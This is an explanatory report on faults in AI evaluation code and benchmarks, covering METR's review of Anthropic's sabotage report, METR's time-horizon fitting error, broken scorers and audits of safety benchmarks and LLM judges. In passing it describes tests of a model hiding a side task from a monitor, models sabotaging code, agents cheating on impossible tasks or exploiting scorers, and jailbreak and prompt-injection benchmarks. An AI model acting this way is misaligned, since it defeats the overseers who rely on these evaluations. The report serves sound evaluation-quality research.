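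### What METR could inspect

Anthropic gave METR the full text of the sabotage report in February 2026, including five passages it removed from the public version. It also shared a draft of the Alignment Stress Testing team's review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR does not list any evaluation code among the materials it received.

Its questions did uncover problems that readers of the public report couldn't have seen. One concerned a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task during normal work without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological issues and that the model probably performed worse than reported. As a result, METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at hiding such tasks, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the report's other experiments.

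The other problem resembles leaving crashed runs out of a denominator. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the exercises. Someone at Anthropic had then looked through the unscanned exercises and found that they did not seem more worrying than the rest. METR wrote that this check had substantially reduced its uncertainty.

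Elsewhere, METR accepted Anthropic's description of evidence without reporting that it had seen the evidence itself. For example, METR suggested that transcripts could show whether the model reasoned openly about cheating on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR withdrew the point. METR had no particular reason to doubt Anthropic's account, and withdrawing the point was reasonable if the account was accurate. But an assessor who relies on such answers can't catch a mistake that the company has missed.

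Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. The two had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and because the arrangement was still a pilot, Anthropic could veto the entire review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training, and said this didn't affect its main conclusions. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive details.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mostly accepted that models trained in Anthropic's current way are unlikely to have dangerous goals, but it found significant weaknesses in the argument for this claim. The claim was also Anthropic's first reason for not worrying about Opus 4.6 debugging its own tests. METR was uncertain whether the model could hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests.

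METR advised Anthropic to red-team its pull request review by deliberately trying to get something harmful past the reviewers, to find out whether a model could sabotage the company's code. The same exercise could include ordinary scoring errors, such as a wrong denominator or a default that turns a crash into a pass. Counting how many of these errors the reviewers caught would provide evidence that is now missing. A company could then estimate d from its own staff's reviews of its own code, instead of borrowing an estimate from experiments on Java programs.

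Safety reports could also include basic facts about review. For example, McCaslin and colleagues' proposed reporting standard could include questions about whether someone other than the author had read the scoring code and whether anyone had changed it after the final runs began. A developer could answer both without revealing how a dangerous test works.

### How the four predictions hold up

It is still unknown whether trusted staff merge small edits to scorers without review, but the published rules don't openly allow it. Inspect Evals tells contributors to expect a review and mentions no exemption for small changes or senior people.

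The review process also has two narrower gaps. Reviewers may add their own commits to a contributor's pull request, particularly for small changes, so the person who approves the final version may also have written part of it. Inspect Evals also does not run its full AI review on a pull request that updates only an evaluation's listed results in the register, although a person still handles it. In both cases a small change gets less scrutiny than a large one, though neither is the exemption that Eisty and Carver's respondents described. No known study has used the collection's public merge history to test the prediction.

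The evidence partly contradicts the prediction that evaluators rarely have a checklist making someone responsible for whether a score measures the right thing. Before the register opened, Inspect Evals required a report on whether the scoring was valid, and a human maintainer had to be satisfied that the code was correct. This is close to what the surveyed research software engineers wanted. However, the project dropped the requirement for new evaluations because it took too much work, which suggests that such a checklist is hard to sustain without more staff. The UK institute's standard specifies a reviewer but not what to check, and Anthropic's system card doesn't establish whether the company has such a checklist for its own harness.

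Staffing at the smaller organisations gives some support to the prediction that few reviewers understand both the danger and the code. Arcadia Impact listed six people working on Inspect Evals in 2025, all with a background in software, engineering or data analysis. One had worked on hacking and autonomous systems at the UK institute, and Arcadia Impact described none of them as a biologist or chemist. This fits the expectation that the shortage affects tests of hacking least. The evidence is weak because a short staff list doesn't cover everything people know, and reviewers can consult the benchmark's authors or users. However, Abbas and colleagues write that judging the quality of an evaluation often requires expertise in its subject.

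This prediction has not been tested at large companies. Anthropic has a biology team and a hacking team that evaluate the model, so it employs people who understand the dangers. The system card doesn't report how many of them read the code that scores their tests, or how often they review changes with the engineers.

The prediction that deadlines shorten review has the most direct support, but that support is incomplete. Anthropic has confirmed that its staff fixed evaluation code under time pressure, and it thinks teams might accept changes they don't understand. It did not report that this had happened, or that anyone had reviewed a change less carefully than usual. Arcadia Impact described requests from prominent users that needed attention within about 24 hours, and tried to keep some staff time free for them. An urgent fix could get a hurried review, or a prompt one from someone kept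 available for that purpose.

Outside reviewers may not have the same deadline, but their review can arrive too late to affect a release. METR began its official review of Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, after Anthropic had launched the model, and sent its first draft two weeks later. It acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

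## Documented errors that changed published evaluation results

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, has also corrected its own figures. In March 2026 it fixed a mistake in the code that calculates time horizons, its best-known measure of what AI models can do. It published the formulas used before and after the fix, so anyone can work out how the mistake distorted the results.

### A penalty that flattened the curve

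A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert would need. METR uses about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. The analysis code then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

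Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. For each model, the code estimates the time horizon h and the slope β, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is one half.

The corrected code chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, which means maximising a quantity called the log-likelihood, or L. Until 3 March 2026, the code maximised something else:

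C × L − β², with C = 10

The second term is a penalty on steep slopes. C multiplies the data term, so a smaller C gives the penalty more influence. Statisticians often add such penalties, known as regularisation, to keep a statistical model from fitting noise. This one pulled β towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that an AI model is as likely to finish a day's work as a one-minute task. METR now considers this penalty poorly motivated.

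METR found that the penalty tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Because the penalty doesn't involve h, the fitted h must still make the curve's average success rate, over all the weighted tasks, equal the model's real average. If a strong model passes most tasks, a flatter curve predicts too many failures on the short ones. The fit offsets this by moving the 50% point to a longer task, which raises predicted success on the long ones. For a weak model, a flatter curve predicts too many successes on long tasks, so the 50% point moves to a shorter task.

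A hypothetical suite of six equally weighted tasks, lasting 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes, illustrates the rough size of the effect. Suppose the penalty flattens every curve by a fifth, lowering β from 0.90 to 0.72.

| Model's average success rate (illustrative) | Horizon with the right slope | Horizon with the flatter slope |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.5 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 50% | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |
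| 20% | 2 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed 80% of the time. This equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter slope (a smaller β) usually lowers it. For the strong model in the example, it falls from about 110 minutes to 92, even though the 50% horizon rises. The same mistake could therefore make a model look more dangerous to readers worried about occasional success on long tasks and less dangerous to those worried about reliable agents.

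### A 20% error inside a wide interval

The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR published an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and corrected it to about 12 hours eleven days later, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR employee.

The corrected figure has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The correction moved the estimate by less than a tenth of that interval's width on a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity that doubles every few months.

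Changes of this size also happen when nobody has made a mistake. In January 2026 METR moved its evaluations from its own software to Inspect and compared the two on the same tasks. According to METR (2026), the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the new software, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Someone who saw o3's figure fall by 17% would have had little reason to suspect a bug. One of the main researchers behind the measure had warned in a METR note that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

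In its note on the correction, METR doesn't say who found the mistake, how they found it, or when it began. But METR calls the penalty the "original regularization", which suggests that the penalty had affected published horizons since the first ones came out in March 2025, about a year before the correction.

Having found one mistake, METR tested how much the results depended on its other choices. Several of them mattered more than the penalty did.

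| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the slope penalty | About 14.5 hours to 12 |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% (typical of recent models) |
| Fitting other reasonable curves | Down by up to about 35% |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | Down 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths | Down roughly 25–40%, very uncertain |

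The alternatives don't show that the true horizon is much lower than 12 hours. The estimate from private tasks, for instance, is lower mostly because it excludes a few public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 scored highly. METR thinks those scores are legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. But most of the choices METR examined lowered the 50% figure, and readers could not have known that from the original estimate.

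The penalty mattered even though the results stayed inside the interval. The interval mainly reflects which tasks are in the suite, and METR says these errors are highly correlated between models, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises all their results. The penalty instead pushed strong and weak models in opposite directions, so it exaggerated progress over time. In the note, the METR researcher describes the long-run trend as more important than the exact horizon of any model.

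The effect on the trend was probably small. METR's January estimate for an early version of GPT-4 was 3.5 minutes. Reaching 14.5 hours from there takes about 8.0 doublings, and reaching 12 hours takes about 7.7. Even if the GPT-4 estimate was a fifth too low, which is probably more than the real error, reaching 12 hours would still take about 7.4. On this rough comparison of two models, the penalty made progress look 4% to 8% faster than it was. METR's change of tasks in January had a larger effect, shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

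### Whether a risk judgement would have changed

In November 2025, METR used time horizons to judge whether OpenAI's next models could be dangerous. It considered whether AI could speed up AI research more than tenfold, and whether a model could acquire and keep the resources to operate independently of people. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then extrapolated from OpenAI's past progress to get a pessimistic projection of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

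METR thought that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours would be too little for either danger. It concluded that the risk from further development was low unless progress suddenly sped up.

Correcting the penalty would support that conclusion, because it would lower recent models' horizons. An error of the same size in the other direction wouldn't have reversed the conclusion. If the projection had been 20% too low, the correct figure would have been about 16 hours 45 minutes. The correct figure would have reached 20 hours only if the projection had been about a third too low.

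The margin for error was therefore large in this case, but it would have been smaller a few months later. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, was already above the pessimistic projection for April, while the corrected estimate of 12 hours was below it. The comparison is loose because the projection was for OpenAI's models and used an older set of tasks, but someone watching for a sudden break in the trend could have reached a different conclusion after the fix.

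The correction made less difference to the METR employee's own forecast. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. When she wrote the post, after the correction, she thought that was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A mistake in the fitted curve matters more in that range because few tasks are long enough to show where a strong model begins to fail.

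### Whether a code reviewer could have caught it

METR corrected the fit by changing one number in its code. It kept the penalty but raised C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter. A reviewer of the old version would have seen a valid setting in a program that ran normally. To object, the reviewer would have needed to know what C does and to ask why anyone would expect a slope near zero.

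A very similar line of code, pulling each model's slope towards the average instead of towards zero, could have been a good idea. METR tested the extreme case, in which all models share one slope, and of the curves it compared, this one best predicted results held out from the fit. A reviewer who knew only that penalties are common in statistics could have approved either line.

Whether code review should catch such a mistake depends on the written description of the method that the reviewer checks the code against. If the description calls for the most likely h and β, the penalty contradicts it, and a careful reviewer should notice. If the description includes the penalty, the code is correct and the error is in the method. An engineer checking the code against the description would approve it, so a statistician has to question the method. This is a good argument for the two-stage review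 that one of Eisty and Carver's respondents wanted, with a science review before the technical one.

Some faults in a method aren't visible in any line of code. METR measured the effect of one such fault by rerunning the analysis with Opus 4.6's results changed so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted slope, which lengthens the estimated horizon of a strong model.

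METR has people check its evaluations before publishing them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how software and staff flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and how several people then review those runs and decide on any changes to their scores. The results then go into the analysis code. The penalty was applied at that later step, so it would have been the same even if the reviewers had judged every run correctly.

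METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders could have found the setting too. At least one outsider, Gus Hamilton, has fitted a different type of curve to the data, and METR included that curve in its own comparison. Public code lets more people look for mistakes, but someone still has to question the specific value that is wrong.

### Tasks and scoring functions that were wrong

The November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also describes an error that made models look less capable. METR's staff read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model and found that some tasks were broken. Some required abilities or tools that the agent lacked, and others had ambiguous instructions, so the scoring code recorded failures that were caused by the tasks themselves.

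When METR left out seven problem tasks, the model's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase of about 28%. This change is larger than the one the penalty caused, and it matters more for safety because the original figure understated the model's horizon. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same proportion, so the problem tasks had also affected METR's evaluation of that model, published in August 2025.

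METR kept the lower number as its main estimate and reported the higher one as a check. It had good reason to do so, because its staff had looked only at failures and so could find tasks that were unfairly hard but not scorers that gave too much credit. Removing only the errors that lower a score always raises it. Still, a reader who saw only the headline figure would not have known that METR had already found faults that lowered it.

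The 28% would not have changed the risk judgement either. If the pessimistic projection rose by the same proportion, it would be about 17 hours 15 minutes. If the penalty had also inflated the projection by the most it inflated any recent model's horizon, correcting both errors would leave it at about 13 hours 45 minutes, close to where it started. Two errors that nearly cancel are harder to notice than either would be alone. The figures are rough, because the projection also depends on how fast earlier models improved.

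A code reviewer could have caught some of these faults, such as ambiguous instructions, by reading the task and its scorer together. A missing tool is harder to spot because the task may look complete even when the agent's environment lacks the tool.

In January 2026 METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228. It removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, generally because the descriptions were confusing, models could easily cheat, or, in METR's words, "the scoring function had errors". METR doesn't say how many tasks had each problem. Scoring errors could explain at most 55 of these changes, affecting about a third of the original tasks, and probably explain far fewer.

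Some horizons then changed far more than they did after the penalty fix. GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different mix of tasks and to random variation. Because METR added 73 tasks at the same time, the 55% increase does not measure the size of a bug. Corrections often have this problem. When an evaluator repairs scorers and replaces tasks in the same release, readers have almost no way to tell how much the faulty scorers had mattered.

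### Failures recorded as successes

*Position* describes a harness that recorded every script failure as a success. The harness compared ways of using AI agents for machine-learning research, and its 3,700 lines were split between a Python client and a Go backend. One component determined whether a script had succeeded, but a default value in the other hid the result.

An invented example shows how this could happen, since the paper doesn't reproduce the faulty code. Suppose the backend sends the client a field called "outcome", but the client looks for one called "result". When the client doesn't find that field, it uses its default value, "passed". Neither program raises an error, and the database records every result as a success.

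The tests and an inspection of the output missed the fault, which the developers found by searching the database in detail. The paper doesn't report how long the error lasted, how much it changed the scores or whether it affected any published result.

An error like this would always raise the recorded success rate. If success means completing a cyberattack, the model looks more dangerous than it is. If success means refusing to help with one, a model that never refuses could get a perfect score. In the terms of the misclassification formula, the harness then misses every harmful output.

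A reviewer who read only one side of the connection could easily miss the mismatch in names. The default of counting a missing verdict as a pass is easier to question, because the reviewer doesn't need to know what the backend is supposed to send. It would be safer for the program to stop with an error. It would be useful to check how any scorer handles missing verdicts.

In the same project, scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known performance, and the developers suspected a bug in the harness. The harness was working correctly, but the language model kept choosing the same component for its solutions, and that component could do no better. Changing the harness to remove the ceiling would have introduced an error into working code.

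### What happens to the old numbers

METR's penalty was relatively easy to correct, because METR had kept the result of every attempt and could refit the curves without running any model. In a one-line notice dated 3 March 2026, on the page that carries the figures, METR reported that it had corrected a regularisation mistake that affected its measurements. The notice doesn't give the size or direction of the change, but METR explained both in a longer note about two weeks later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also lists the fix.

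When METR corrects a figure, copies published elsewhere may remain uncorrected. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its figures directly from METR and has to be updated when METR changes them. A report that gave 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 in February will still give that figure unless its publisher notices the correction.

A mistake in the tasks or in how the harness runs a model is more expensive to repair, because refitting the old results may not help. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes how the collection marks such changes with a version for each task, such as 3-A. The letter changes when only the way to call the task has changed, which leaves old scores comparable, and the number changes when old scores may no longer be comparable. A fair comparison may then require rerunning every older model, which can be expensive for tests of agents. Users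 can learn from the version number that a comparison may be unsafe, but not whether an old score was too high or too low.

### What the cases cannot show

| | METR's slope penalty | Broken tasks in METR's tests | Faulty scoring functions in METR's tests | Failures recorded as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What went wrong** | The code fitted curves that were too flat | Agents failed tasks that were unfair or unclear | The code scored some tasks wrongly | A default value hid the real verdict |
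| **Effect on the figure** | Recent models' 50% horizons too high; the fix cut them by up to 20% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon too low; 28% higher without seven tasks | Not reported separately | Success rate too high; size not reported |
| **How long it lasted** | Until March 2026, probably from March 2025 | From August 2025 or earlier | Until January 2026 at the latest for repaired or removed tasks | Not reported |
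| **How it came to light** | Not explained in METR's note | Staff read failed runs | METR revised its set of tasks | Developers searched the database |
| **Could a code reviewer have seen it?** | Yes, with knowledge of statistics | Some of it | Probably, for simple errors | Yes, by questioning the default or reading both components |

Three of the four cases come from METR, which publishes its analysis code, dates its changes and explains some of them at length. This makes its mistakes easier to find and write about, so the count is not evidence that METR makes more mistakes than other evaluators.

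Counting published corrections can mislead readers about which evaluator is more careful. Suppose one evaluator makes 10 errors in a year, finds five and publishes a correction for each. Another makes 20, finds four and publishes a correction for only one. A reader who took fewer corrections as a sign of fewer errors would trust the second evaluator more, even though it made twice as many.

Some corrections also reach the public only indirectly, as when METR's review disclosed the problems with Anthropic's side-task experiments. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had a say in what METR published. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before METR could publish it. There is no sign that they removed a correction, and the report discloses its broken tasks, but readers can't tell whether the approval process kept anything out.

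The largest gap in this record is the errors that nobody has found. Four cases are also far too few to test whether reassuring errors last longer than alarming ones. The penalty made recent models look more capable, and the broken tasks made them look less capable. METR found the broken tasks because it was looking for reasons its estimate might be too low, so the direction of those errors reflects what it was looking for. Estimating how common errors are would require choosing a set of evaluations in advance, checking them all in the same way, and counting the sound ones as well as the flawed ones.

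## Audits that searched evaluations for defects

Since 2025, several research teams have picked sets of benchmarks and searched them for defects. These audits give defect rates, which a list of corrections can't. Most audits cover tests of abilities such as programming or using websites. A few cover safety tests, and some measure how often LLM judges are wrong.

### Ten benchmarks and a checklist

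Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined benchmarks in which an AI agent acts over many steps and judged each by two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A task that an agent can pass by doing nothing breaks this condition, even if the scorer works as intended. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task, so a scorer that rejects correct answers breaks it.

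The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards. They then assessed ten of the open-source ones, favouring popular benchmarks and covering every type of ability. A benchmark got one point for each applicable item it satisfied. When the checklist pointed to a problem, the researchers ran an experiment to confirm it and measure its effect.

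Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. With only ten benchmarks, the 95% interval around 70% would run from about 40% to 89% even if the researchers had chosen them at random. The counts also give small and large flaws equal weight, though their effects varied enormously. The last row of the table is a cybersecurity benchmark that the researchers repaired separately.

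| Benchmark | What went wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing passed the impossible tasks | An agent that returned empty answers scored 38% |
| KernelBench (GPU programs) | The tests varied their inputs too little | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | The harness did not isolate the tests from the agent | 100% possible without solving any task |
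| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching, and an LLM judge that accepted empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (web browser tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench (hacking web applications) | The scorer accepted signs of an attack as proof that it had worked | About 33 points too high |

In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that returned empty answers passed them all and beat one built on GPT-4o. The comparison code was correct, so to find the flaw a reviewer would have had to ask what score a useless agent would get, which is easy to check by running one.

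OSWorld's scoring code looked for particular elements on live web pages, and it worked until the owners of those pages changed them. By the time of the audit, 13 of the 46 browser tasks were broken. Reviewers probably would not have caught this defect before the code was merged, because the pages had not yet changed, although they could have objected to relying on live websites at all.

CVE-Bench is the closest of these to a test of dangerous abilities, and its errors made agents look more dangerous than they were. Besides the scorer's mistake, a fault in the network setup let agents register a success without carrying out the attack. The researchers found the fault only after noticing that agents kept passing in trial runs. Fixing it lowered success rates by a further 10%.

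Many benchmark flaws are in code that all the tasks share. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an automated audit of whether agents could get high scores by cheating, found that design flaws exposed at least 90% of the tasks in every benchmark but one. These flaws came from assumptions built into the whole benchmark rather than from mistakes in single tasks. One careful review of the shared code could therefore protect thousands of tasks.

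### A coding test that needed physicists

SciCode, a benchmark included in Inspect Evals, tests scientific programming. Each problem is a chain of smaller steps, and a model must pass every step to solve it. By mid-2026 the strongest models had all stalled at around 60% of the steps. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng et al., 2026) checked all 65 test problems to find out why. A reviewer re-derived each problem's answers from the science, and a second round of review tried to refute every suspected defect.

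The audit found 263 defects. Its detailed counts cover 262, because they exclude one problem that had no unique answer. Of these, 192 made the scorer reject correct solutions, affecting 58 of the 64 remaining problems. Only eight made a test too lenient, and the rest had no effect in either direction.

Hu and colleagues then ran twelve models on both versions. The models solved 45–60% of steps and 9–27% of whole problems on the original, and 84–98% of steps and 69–92% of whole problems on the corrected version. The ranking also changed, and the model that had solved the most problems on the original fell to sixth. If SciCode had tested a dangerous ability with a threshold of 75% of steps, the correction would have moved all twelve models from below the threshold to above it.

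Some of that increase could come from easier problems, since many corrections added missing instructions. Hu and colleagues argue that they added only what a problem needs to have a definite answer. For four models, they traced all 164 newly passed steps to documented corrections. But every reviewer was also an author of the paper, so nobody has checked the corrections independently.

The researchers classified 150 of the 192 defects as recognisable only to someone with specialist knowledge of the physics or mathematics, which is the most important finding for code review. In one problem, a formula had a minus sign where it needed a plus. The code ran and produced a plausible matrix, so a reviewer had to know that a matrix of this kind must preserve lengths to see the error.

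An engineer who doesn't know the science could recognise at most 42 of the 192 defects, so d in the survival model would be no higher than about 22% for this set. A team of such engineers would gain more from one reviewer who knows the science than from several more engineers, though reviewers who know both the science and software engineering are hard to find. SciCode is an extreme case because its problems come from research in physics, chemistry and similar fields.

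### Too strict or too lenient

SciCode's scorers were mostly too strict, but most of the defects found in a different audit made scorers too lenient. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating scorers, tested the official scorers of several agent benchmarks by running right and wrong answers through them. In Agents' Last Exam, the scorers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the scorers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece removed. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the scorers for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output.

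The difference probably comes partly from where the auditors looked. Hu and colleagues investigated why strong models were failing, which tends to uncover tests that are too strict, while feeding a scorer incomplete answers tends to uncover tests that are too lenient. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which is explicit about this limit, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, so it could find runs the benchmarks had wrongly failed but none they had wrongly passed.

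An evaluator with time to check only some verdicts should start with those that could make a model look safer than it is. These are the runs scored as failures in a test of dangerous abilities, and the runs scored as safe in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### Letting the models' answers point to bad questions

Working through every problem, as Hu and colleagues did, takes too long for a benchmark with thousands of questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used models' answers to decide which questions people should read. They started from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything relevant about the model, then its chance of answering a question correctly must have this form:

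p = σ(θ − z)

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. A higher θ raises the chance of success on every question, so across many models, success on one question should correlate with success on the others. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models pass, the question, its answer key or the scorer may be faulty.

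The researchers calculated how well each question correlated with the rest, and gave experts the 50 most suspicious ones from each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, the experts confirmed serious flaws in 42 of the 50, or 84%. For most of the benchmarks, it remains unknown what share of all the faulty questions the method found.

In the paper, 84% is the highest of nine results, but Stanford University's news article *Researchers work to squash 'fantastic bugs' hidden in AI benchmarks* presents it as the result across all nine benchmarks. The article also reports that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid. That 5% seems to come from an estimate for the questions in a single benchmark, GSM8K, which tests school mathematics.

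The number of defects found in GSM8K also depended on whether reviewers checked the scorer. Earlier reviewers had looked only for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Truong and colleagues also looked at how the HELM leaderboard, the source of their data, had graded the models' replies. In a separate trial, they had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions and a person check its judgements. About 30 questions were faulty. Roughly 28 of these (93%) had grading errors, and only two had a bad question or answer key. The grader took the last number in a reply as the answer and compared it too literally, so "15.0" did not match "15".

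The statistical method is less suited to private safety tests. It finds questions that behave differently from the others, so it could miss a bug that affects every question in the same way, such as a wrong denominator. It also works best with results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. A company that has written a secret test of weapons knowledge is unlikely to have such results.

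### Benchmarks that measure safety

One of the nine benchmarks was AIR-Bench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. One of its original authors reviewed the flagged questions. One question asked, in Australian slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company, to see whether the model would write a negative stereotype. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores.

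AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, also makes it hard to tell safety from incompetence. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran it and three other agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The scorer records refusals separately but doesn't use that record to calculate the main score.

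Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89. The score alone doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts. On R-Judge, where models classify records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, the same model misclassified 96% of the safe records.

R-Judge is also flawed, because its main score, F1, gives too much credit for always answering "unsafe". F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" is right 52.7% of the time. It also catches every unsafe record, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A reviewer who checked only the formula would approve the code,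 because it calculates F1 correctly.

Some safety benchmarks contain ordinary coding errors. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, read the code of the simulated tools that agents use in four benchmarks, including AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. At least 5 of AgentDojo's 25 tools for changing the simulated world did not match their descriptions. For example, the car-rental tool included the customer's end time in its success message but did not save it.

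An attentive reviewer could catch that error by comparing the description with the code. But a faulty tool doesn't always change a score. In tau2-bench, another of the four benchmarks, the researchers found two defects, but none of the reference solutions reached either one.

Other problems with safety benchmarks have little to do with the code. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Their recommendations include mapping what a benchmark can't measure and connecting its goals better to the real world. Reviewing pull requests would do little to achieve either.

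### How often LLM judges are wrong

Many safety benchmarks depend on an LLM judge, and the judge's error rate can exceed the rate it is measuring. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Judged against human labels, their group of LLM judges passed 16.4% of the harmful replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones.

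These rates can't be right for the benchmark's own results. If judges flag 37.9% of harmless replies, the reported rate of unsafe replies should be at least 37.9%, even for a model that never gives a harmful reply. The benchmark's reported rates were 11.1% without the attacks and 18.7% with them. Putting 18.7% into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true rate of about −42%, which is impossible.

The most likely explanation is that the human-labelled replies were harder to judge than the benchmark's typical reply, which may often be a plain refusal. The labelled set had 859 replies to only 15 underlying requests, and one person labelled all but 40 of the replies. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the unsafe rates as precise. They still consider the judges stable enough to rank models, but acknowledge that the errors may differ between models and attacks.

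*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how strongly the choice of replies affects a judge's apparent accuracy. Its researchers collected human labels for 6,642 replies to harmful requests, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Nearly all the replies were part of an attack or repeated attempt. People considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other safety judges did little better than chance. Agreement between the judges did not guarantee accuracy, since nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer on some kinds of request.

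One of the four judges was Llama Guard 3. Its 8-billion-parameter version agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 replies in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). That result doesn't contradict the larger audit, which left out every reply that the first judge had passed as safe, and so left out most of the easy refusals. For the same reason, the larger audit can't show how much harmful content judges miss.

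Audits of judges can also contain the kind of mistake they are meant to find. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 270 replies and found 26 missed harms and 10 false alarms. It reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both rates are calculated by dividing by all 270 replies. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 replies were harmful and 75 harmless. Dividing the missed harms by the harmful replies, and the false alarms by the harmless ones, gives an error rate of about 13% in both cases.

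The paper treats its rates of successful attacks as lower bounds because the judge made more false negatives than false positives. That was true in the sample, where most replies were harmful. But if the false negative and false positive rates are both 13%, the judge will overstate the rate of harmful replies for any model that gives them less than half the time. A model with a true rate of 10% would get a reported rate of about 21%.

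Human labels aren't perfect either. Maple and colleagues had nine people independently label the same 40 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. *Veritas* found that a judge MCP-Atlas uses for all its tasks was also inconsistent, changing its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 cases.

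### Which defects a code reviewer could catch

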